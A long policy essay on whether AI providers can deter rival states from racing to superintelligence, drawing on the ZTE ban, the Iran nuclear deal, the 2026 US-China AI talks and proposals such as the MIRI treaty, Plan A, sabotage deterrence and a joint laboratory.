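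The closest precedent is the American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm. In 2017 ZTE admitted breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and agreed to pay a fine and discipline the employees responsible. American officials found that it had paid many of them bonuses instead, and in April 2018 they barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped most of its operations within weeks. Xi Jinping then appealed to President Trump, who said too many Chinese jobs were at risk. ZTE paid a second fine, of $1 billion, and the ban ended in July.

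The United States carried out its threat to cut off ZTE's supplies, and the potential loss was enormous. But the United States restored supplies within three months, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. A government has much less to fear from a cut-off it expects to end after a few months of bargaining than from a permanent one.

A recipient can also cheat in small steps, which Schelling calls "salami tactics". Suppose an agreement limits the computing power a state may use to train a single model. The state goes 5 percent over the limit, then 10 percent, and says each time that its engineers misjudged the run. If the provider punished any one of these violations, it would lose a large market over a small excess, so it may do nothing until the state is far over the limit.

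The provider has more reason to stop some benefits than others. If it stops selling chips to a racing state, it loses revenue but also slows a dangerous rival. If it cuts that state's hospitals off from a language model, it loses revenue and gains little except a reputation for carrying out its threats. A recipient should therefore take a threat to its chip supply more seriously than a threat to its ordinary civilian services.

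### Why a convincing threat can weaken the assurance

Schelling's requirement that a target must expect to escape harm if it complies can be hard to meet. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that strong states often fail to coerce weak ones because the target expects punishment whatever it does. His cases include South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He calls the underlying problem an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable can also make the target doubt that it will be spared if it complies.

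Suppose a provider passes a law that lets officials stop AI services overnight, without approval from a court or allied governments. The recipient might raise its estimate of q from 0.6 to 0.9. But officials could also use the law in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, so the recipient might lower its estimate of a from 0.9 to 0.5. The product aq would then fall from 0.54 to 0.45, giving the recipient less reason to comply even though the provider's threat is more credible.

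Commercial interests have the opposite effect. An American cloud company that earned billions of dollars a year in China would lobby to keep the business, which should make Beijing more confident that the service would continue. But the company would also lobby against a cut-off after a breakout. A provider that pays recipients in cash has no such lobby, so they may find its threat to stop paying easier to believe than its promise to continue.

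### Promises to a state that is falling behind

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell explains how two states can go to war even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would prefer a deal. If the balance of power is about to shift quickly, the declining state cannot trust the rising one to honour a deal once it is strong enough to demand better terms. The declining state may therefore fight before the balance shifts.

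The same problem can arise over AI without a war. Suppose AI will eventually produce wealth worth 100, and a race would waste 20 of it. The winner would get the remaining 80 and the loser nothing. A follower with a 30 percent chance of winning expects to gain 24 by racing now.

If the follower abstains for several years while the provider keeps developing AI, its chance of winning might fall to 5 percent. Racing would then be worth only 4 to it, so the provider would not need to pay more than 4 to stop it from racing. Because the follower can foresee this, it will abstain only if it receives at least 20 before its chance falls that far.

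But most of the wealth does not exist yet. If the provider can pay only 10 in advance, the two sides race, even though an agreement would have left them 20 more to divide. The provider could promise to pay 30 later, but by then it would have little reason to keep the promise.

| Follower's chance of winning after years of restraint | What racing would be worth then | Payment it needs beforehand |
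|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | 4 |
| 20% | 16 | 8 |
| 15% | 12 | 12 |
| 5% | 4 | 20 |

A provider with 10 to spend can reach an agreement if the follower's chance stays at or above 17.5 percent. The provider could keep it there by slowing its own development, which would also make abstaining safer. Alternatively, the follower could keep its engineers and data centres ready to resume work, which would give the provider a continuing reason to pay. But that would also make a breakout faster, and the response window is already likely to shrink during a long pause.

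*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses "tying hands" as one way to make such a promise believable. The state making the promise arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks it. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would hold it against him if he didn't.

Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation. A government that planned to exploit its advantage could make the same promise as an honest one, then break it once strong enough. Only a penalty larger than the gains it expected from breaking the promise would stop it.

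A fixed sum would hardly be large enough. A $100 billion bond is about 0.3 percent of America's annual output today. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same bond would be about 0.003 percent.

Patell and Guest mainly discuss a promise not to threaten another country's survival. A promise to continue supplying AI benefits would cost a dominant provider much less to keep, since it could easily spare the resources. But it may also be easier to break, because Congress might readily vote to stop paying China even if it would never vote to attack it.

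There is some precedent for a strong state limiting itself to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could still have destroyed American cities, so the United States had a selfish reason to reassure it. A provider would have the same reason to keep its word only as long as the recipient could still hurt it or resume the race.

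### What happened to the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme. It would remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

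In return, the other governments would lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Iran could sell its oil freely again and recover tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad.

The negotiators included a "snapback" provision to make the threat of withdrawal credible. If one of the other governments complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted on their own. This removed much of the doubt about whether the provider would act. But Iran had no equivalent way to force the United States to continue the relief, and could only respond by ceasing to comply too.

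The relief began in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first commitments. Its oil exports roughly doubled, and its economy grew by more than 12 percent in a year. Other benefits were slow to arrive. Large Western banks stayed away because they feared the remaining American sanctions, and Boeing never delivered any of the 80 aircraft it had agreed to sell Iran's national airline. An AI provider could face the same difficulty, because a government can permit its companies to serve a recipient but may not be able to persuade them to do so.

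In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The sanctions he restored could also penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran, so most European firms left even though their governments still supported the deal. Within about a year, Iran's oil exports had fallen from around 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million.

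Patell and Guest's concern about changing intentions fits this case well, because the new president did not want the bargain his predecessor had made. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal at once, because it would not be a treaty.

Powell's problem also arises here, with the roles reversed. Critics of the deal feared that Iran would use the relief to grow richer and then legally expand its nuclear programme once the limits expired. They saw the recipient as the rising power and thought the United States had to act before its own position weakened. A provider may therefore stop providing benefits because it thinks they are strengthening a rival, as many Americans would say about supplying AI to China.

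Iran kept to the limits for another year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade. The Europeans set up a company called INSTEX to handle payments beyond the reach of American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits one after another. It could do this fairly quickly because the deal had allowed it to store the centrifuges it removed. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

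Under President Biden, the United States negotiated over a return to the Iran nuclear deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, and American officials replied that no president could bind his successors. The talks had stalled by late 2022.

Iran kept the means to resume its nuclear programme, but this did not win back its benefits, and it made the country a target. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of United Nations sanctions that August, and the sanctions returned in September. By September 2026 there had been another American war with Iran, and far fewer ships were passing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That month the American and Chinese governments both said that Iran should honour its stated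 commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

An AI provider might be more reliable than the United States was with Iran. American companies did very little business in Iran, so they lost little when the United States left the deal, but they could lose a great deal if it left an AI agreement with China. However, China was a party to the Iran deal and saw the United States leave it. If China's leaders thought an American promise had an even chance of surviving each change of president, and expected three changes during an agreement, they would give the promise a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three.

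### The American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI under President Trump's second administration in September 2026, as part of their regular trade negotiations. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no details of what the two sides discussed. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, which covered AI's risks and public benefits.

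Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They agreed to hold the dialogue's next meeting by November and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The announced terms did not limit either country's AI development, and the United States did not offer China models or computing power in return for restraint.

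Trump made clear he did not want to offer them. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters at the end of the summit. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice the Institute for Progress estimate of roughly six and a half months. CBS News reported that he also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

His reasoning counts against the idea of a bargain with a near rival. Dennis and colleagues thought an extremely dominant United States might offer its competitors limited benefits, but Trump treats a large lead as a reason to share nothing. If later presidents agree with him, China can expect the least generous terms when it is furthest behind, which follows from Powell's argument. The refusal to slow down also makes it more dangerous for China to stay out of the race.

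Trump was answering reporters' questions, and one president's remarks do not determine American policy for the length of an agreement. Bessent sounded more willing to share on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange might well reduce accidents, but it would not strengthen the threat to withdraw benefits, because China would keep what it had learned.

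Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States announced its new rule on remote access to chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control. It does not mention any result from the AI dialogue.

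Bessent announced a more specific result on November 20. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work.

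The two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News. Reports of that round are hard to find, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced.

An incident channel can survive without much trust because both countries gain from it, whoever is ahead. Neither wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set one up, both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. In his view, the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

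The remote-access rule affects both beliefs behind aq. Washington cut Chinese companies off from computing power while relations were improving, at some cost to American chipmakers and their customers in South-East Asia. Beijing should therefore find an American threat to withdraw computing power quite believable. But China had not broken any AI agreement, so it also has reason to think the United States would cut it off whatever it did.

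Beijing called the restrictions on foreign data centres "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On December 1 the commerce ministry described them as an attempt to suppress China's AI development. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that the ministry also complained that the American communications regulator had taken more than 20 measures against China since Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025. The ministry has an interest in exaggerating such grievances, but it would need little exaggeration to persuade Chinese companies that American supplies are unreliable.

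Xi and Trump have also been making very short-term promises. At the September summit they extended their trade truce by two months, but a Chinese bank that rebuilt its systems around an American model would need reliable access to it for years.

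## What proposals add to the threat of withdrawal

A close rival may doubt that the provider would cut off a state that cheats or keep supplying one that complies, and it may value winning far more than the benefits. Several proposals therefore add other pressures. In some, the leading states stop together, which makes it safer for each to abstain. In others, each state could halt the other's computing or sabotage a dangerous project. One would give both sides the same AI, so they would have less to gain by racing.

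### A treaty to stop together

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI considers superintelligence an extinction risk.

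Their draft treaty bans new training runs that use more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations, though people could keep using existing models. Runs between 10²² operations and the limit need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit to train. The treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

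To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what their owners run on them. The United States and China would also each do their own checking, since neither trusts the other.

The treaty mainly makes abstaining safer, because a government that stops racing no longer falls behind its rival. In the earlier worked example, this added almost twice as much deterrence as the whole threat of withdrawal. Tracking chips also raises the chance of detecting a breakout. The penalties are less impressive. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and export controls, which can take months or years to hurt, and say the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project as a last resort. The two leaders could apply all of these together against a small state, but if one of the leaders cheated, the other would have to punish it largely alone.

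The most serious objection is that a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve, and the estimates Barnett cites suggest this happens fast. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete a training run at the limit in about a month, and a government could hide a thousand chips far more easily than a million.

Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition could lower the limit, and that the research ban would slow improvements in algorithms. This is only a partial answer, because inspectors would have to enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, and an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. They concede that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, might expose sensitive information to inspectors, and has too little political support today.

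### The power to halt a rival's computing

A provider cannot take back the chips it has delivered, but engineers might design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from abroad. If the United States held the codes for China's chips, and China held the codes for America's, each could halt the other's AI development.

This would turn computing power that a state already owns into something it could lose within hours. Suppose the leaders who expect to gain 19 by racing also value their country's computing power at 60 and see an 80 percent chance that their rival would detect the breakout. If the rival were certain to respond after detecting it, their expected loss would be 48, well above the gain. Even if the chance of a response were only 40 percent, the expected loss would be 19.2, and they would still abstain. Losing the computing power would also stop or slow the race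 itself, so the threat deters by denial as well as by punishment.

The chips do not yet exist, and a state might find a secret way around the controls. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore assumes that no member can halt another's computing. Finke expects that the main reason to comply would then be the damage that cheating would do to a state's reputation.

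Finke mostly considers how such an agreement should end. The arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys let members withdraw, but none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. Members would then raise the limit on training in steps. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice.

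The notice period is based on how quickly a newcomer could become dangerous. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a state outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit, members could give notice and be free to respond before that state had a data centre to run them in.

A lawful exit gives a frightened government an alternative to cheating and gives its rivals warning. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of their freedom to change course. A government hoping to win by surprise would not announce its plans, so the exit clause is useful mainly for governments that would rather stay but fear being overtaken.

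With a four-month notice period, the provider must also decide when to stop benefits. If it stops them as soon as a state gives notice, the state has already suffered much of the loss from leaving. If they continue through the notice period, the state's leaders still have something to lose and may change their minds.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small team of AI forecasters, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

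Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments would declare their AI chips and let each other inspect the data centres. Developers would publish their research as they did it, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project almost at once. Companies in other countries could catch up. The governments would let AI improve until it matched top human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause while researchers worked on making more capable systems safe.

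Plan A strengthens several of the beliefs deterrence depends on. Leaders could see that their rivals had slowed down, would expect rivals to detect a breakout quickly, and would have less to gain from a small lead. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that he and his co-authors expect inspectors to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 69,000. Alexander says a secret project with that share of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

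That estimate could be far too long if algorithms improve quickly. Kokotajlo replies that if a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years, then without an agreement the largest companies could do it in a few months. Anyone who fears the secret project should therefore fear the present race even more. This is a good argument for trying to slow down, but it does not make the secret project easier to stop.

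#### Destroying the data centres

Both countries would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so they could race much faster than before if the agreement collapsed. Plan A tries to prevent this by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres. The chips would need regular codes from the rival. The data centres would also be in third countries within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example, so that a government could destroy them without attacking its rival's home territory.

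Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piling up in a city that is trying to keep out fire. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. This is a more extreme version of the shrinking response window in Gan's model.

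Forethought doubts that governments would detect a breakout and destroy the data centres within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking, but under Plan A it could also stop the victim of a breakout from responding, because the cheat would destroy the victim's data centres in return. The victim would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, this might mean destroying most of both economies.

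The victim might also weaken its own position in the race. Each country would keep some chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. Forethought gives the following shares for 2040:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing power | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Chips in storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The destruction would take China from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. So if the United States broke the agreement, China would have a strong reason not to destroy anything.

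Suppose a victim values its computing at 60 and would lose 200 if the cheat came to dominate it. It should destroy both sides' computing only if doing so would lower its chance of being dominated by more than 30 percentage points. If its economy depended on AI so heavily that the computing was worth 150, the threshold would rise to 75 points. Growing dependence makes the punishment more severe but reduces the chance that anyone would carry it out.

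Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that using this power should cause great harm, so that governments would use it only to prevent something worse. He argues that if they were too afraid of that harm to act, they must have thought the breakout was probably safe, and he considers even that better than the present race. But a government could also hesitate because it had too little time to decide or hoped to win the race itself.

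He is sympathetic to Forethought's alternative, which is to stop building new data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. If that agreement broke down, neither side would have a huge stock of new chips to race with. But nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and new kinds of AI may be harder to make safe than more copies of a familiar kind. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but would start by limiting chips because a government can add them later far more easily than it can destroy them.

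#### A new means of coercion

A government could also threaten to destroy its rival's computing during a dispute unrelated to a breakout. Suppose China's economy depended on AI much less than America's did. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could threaten to halt both countries' data centres, knowing that the United States would lose more. Leaders in both capitals would have to consider this before signing an agreement, and might prefer an uncertain danger from AI to giving a rival the power to shut down their data centres.

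Kokotajlo accepts that nobody should be able to use this power in a tariff dispute, and he relies on the certainty of retaliation to prevent it. That should work fairly well while both countries depend on AI about equally. It works less well if one of them could bear the loss or has a reckless leader.

Misjudgement is another danger, because experts may disagree about whether a new training method is about to produce superintelligence, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Plan A has no detailed procedure for settling such disagreements. Kokotajlo expects the two governments to argue, bargain and perhaps impose tariffs. He says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

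#### Whether either side would agree

Friedman argues that the features most likely to attract China would repel the United States. China would gain access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But if the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even with better inspections, the two sides would still disagree about how much power each should have.

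Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks China's leaders expect their position to improve with time, so they would have little reason to sign. They might change their minds if they concluded that they could not catch up, but the United States would then be more confident of winning. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. The agreement might be easiest to reach while neither government is sure who will win.

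### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secret interference with a project to an open attack on its data centres. In their view, large AI projects are so vulnerable that this already describes the leading states' position.

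The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on a treaty, a provider or AI benefits, so a state cannot escape it by refusing foreign AI. It works mainly by making success less likely. A 50 percent chance of being stopped would cut a 20 percent chance of winning to 10 percent, which in the earlier example is enough to keep a state from racing, provided that abstaining is safe. The power to sabotage a rival's project could also make abstaining safer, because a state that held back would still have a way to avoid being dominated.

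For sabotage to come in time, a government would have to discover the project, recognise its purpose and act before it succeeded. It might mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for dominance, or do nothing because it was not sure. A saboteur has to act first, on suspicion, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. The target might be a nuclear power that regards the sabotage as an act of war. The threat of sabotage also gives a racing state a reason to hide its project, protect it better and finish sooner.

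Supporters can reply that governments could reduce these dangers by announcing in advance which projects they would not tolerate and starting with limited responses. They could also allow inspections to show that a project is harmless. This would probably make the threat more stable. But it would require much of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace, and a state would still have to trust that admitting inspectors would not help its rival find targets.

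### A joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose that the United States and China build advanced AI in a joint laboratory. Both countries would receive the same models and equal computing power to run them. This proposal is meant to make winning the race less valuable, while the others make winning harder or more dangerous.

Suppose equal access cut the value of winning from 200 to 20, and the value of losing from −20 to −2, because the winner could gain only a small lead over a rival with almost the same AI. Even leaders who saw a 50 percent chance of winning would then expect to gain only 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 by racing, compared with 85 for the original prize. The threat of losing benefits worth 10, with the usual 80 percent chance of punishment, would deter them.

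This change would begin as soon as both countries had the models, and would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. It would also reduce the fear of being dominated, because neither side could get a new system months before the other.

The laboratory's main weakness is that a state could leave with the latest models and improve them in secret, using hidden chips as well as its equal share of the joint ones. The partners could respond by keeping the models in jointly controlled data centres, where neither could copy them. Each would then depend on access that the other might block, a danger China's leaders already see in foreign AI.

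Equal AI would not produce equal power either. China could use the same models to run its larger manufacturing industry, while the United States has a larger nuclear arsenal and more allies. An American president who thinks his country is a year ahead would also have to give up that lead. Katzke and Futerman's case against racing gives him a reason to do so, but only if he wants security more than dominance.

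### What is left for benefits to do

In most of these designs, benefits mainly persuade other countries to join. Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that still refused. Plan A would give them data centres, access to AI and a share of future wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this offer "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

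That may underrate the countries whose help the plan needs, including the Netherlands and Taiwan for control of the chip supply. Mongolia, or whichever country hosted the American data centres, would take a considerable risk, because a great power might one day want to seize them. Kokotajlo suggests offering such countries money, part ownership of the data centres and a view of what happens inside them. A host would also gain leverage, since it could seize the data centres itself.

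A provider could also offer benefits in return for consent to inspection. Kokotajlo's team expects the equipment to cost a few billion dollars at first and to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The loss of secrecy is a bigger drawback than this expense, but a recipient might accept it to get more computing power. A provider could deliver chips only to data centres that admitted inspectors, so that each delivery also made a breakout easier to detect. This arrangement would appeal most to a state that could not get enough chips elsewhere, as China probably could not for several years.

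The plan for deterrence by sabotage relies least on benefits, since sabotage works even on states that receive none. States would join the joint laboratory only for its benefits. The partners could deter a breakout by threatening to cut off shared computing power, but not by demanding the return of models that a state had already copied.

The threat to withdraw benefits might still be useful against small violations. No government would wreck two economies because a rival exceeded a training limit by 5 percent, so the power to destroy data centres does little to stop a state that cheats in small steps. Suspending the next month's chip deliveries would be a much more believable response, because the provider would lose little and could resume deliveries once the state returned to the limit.
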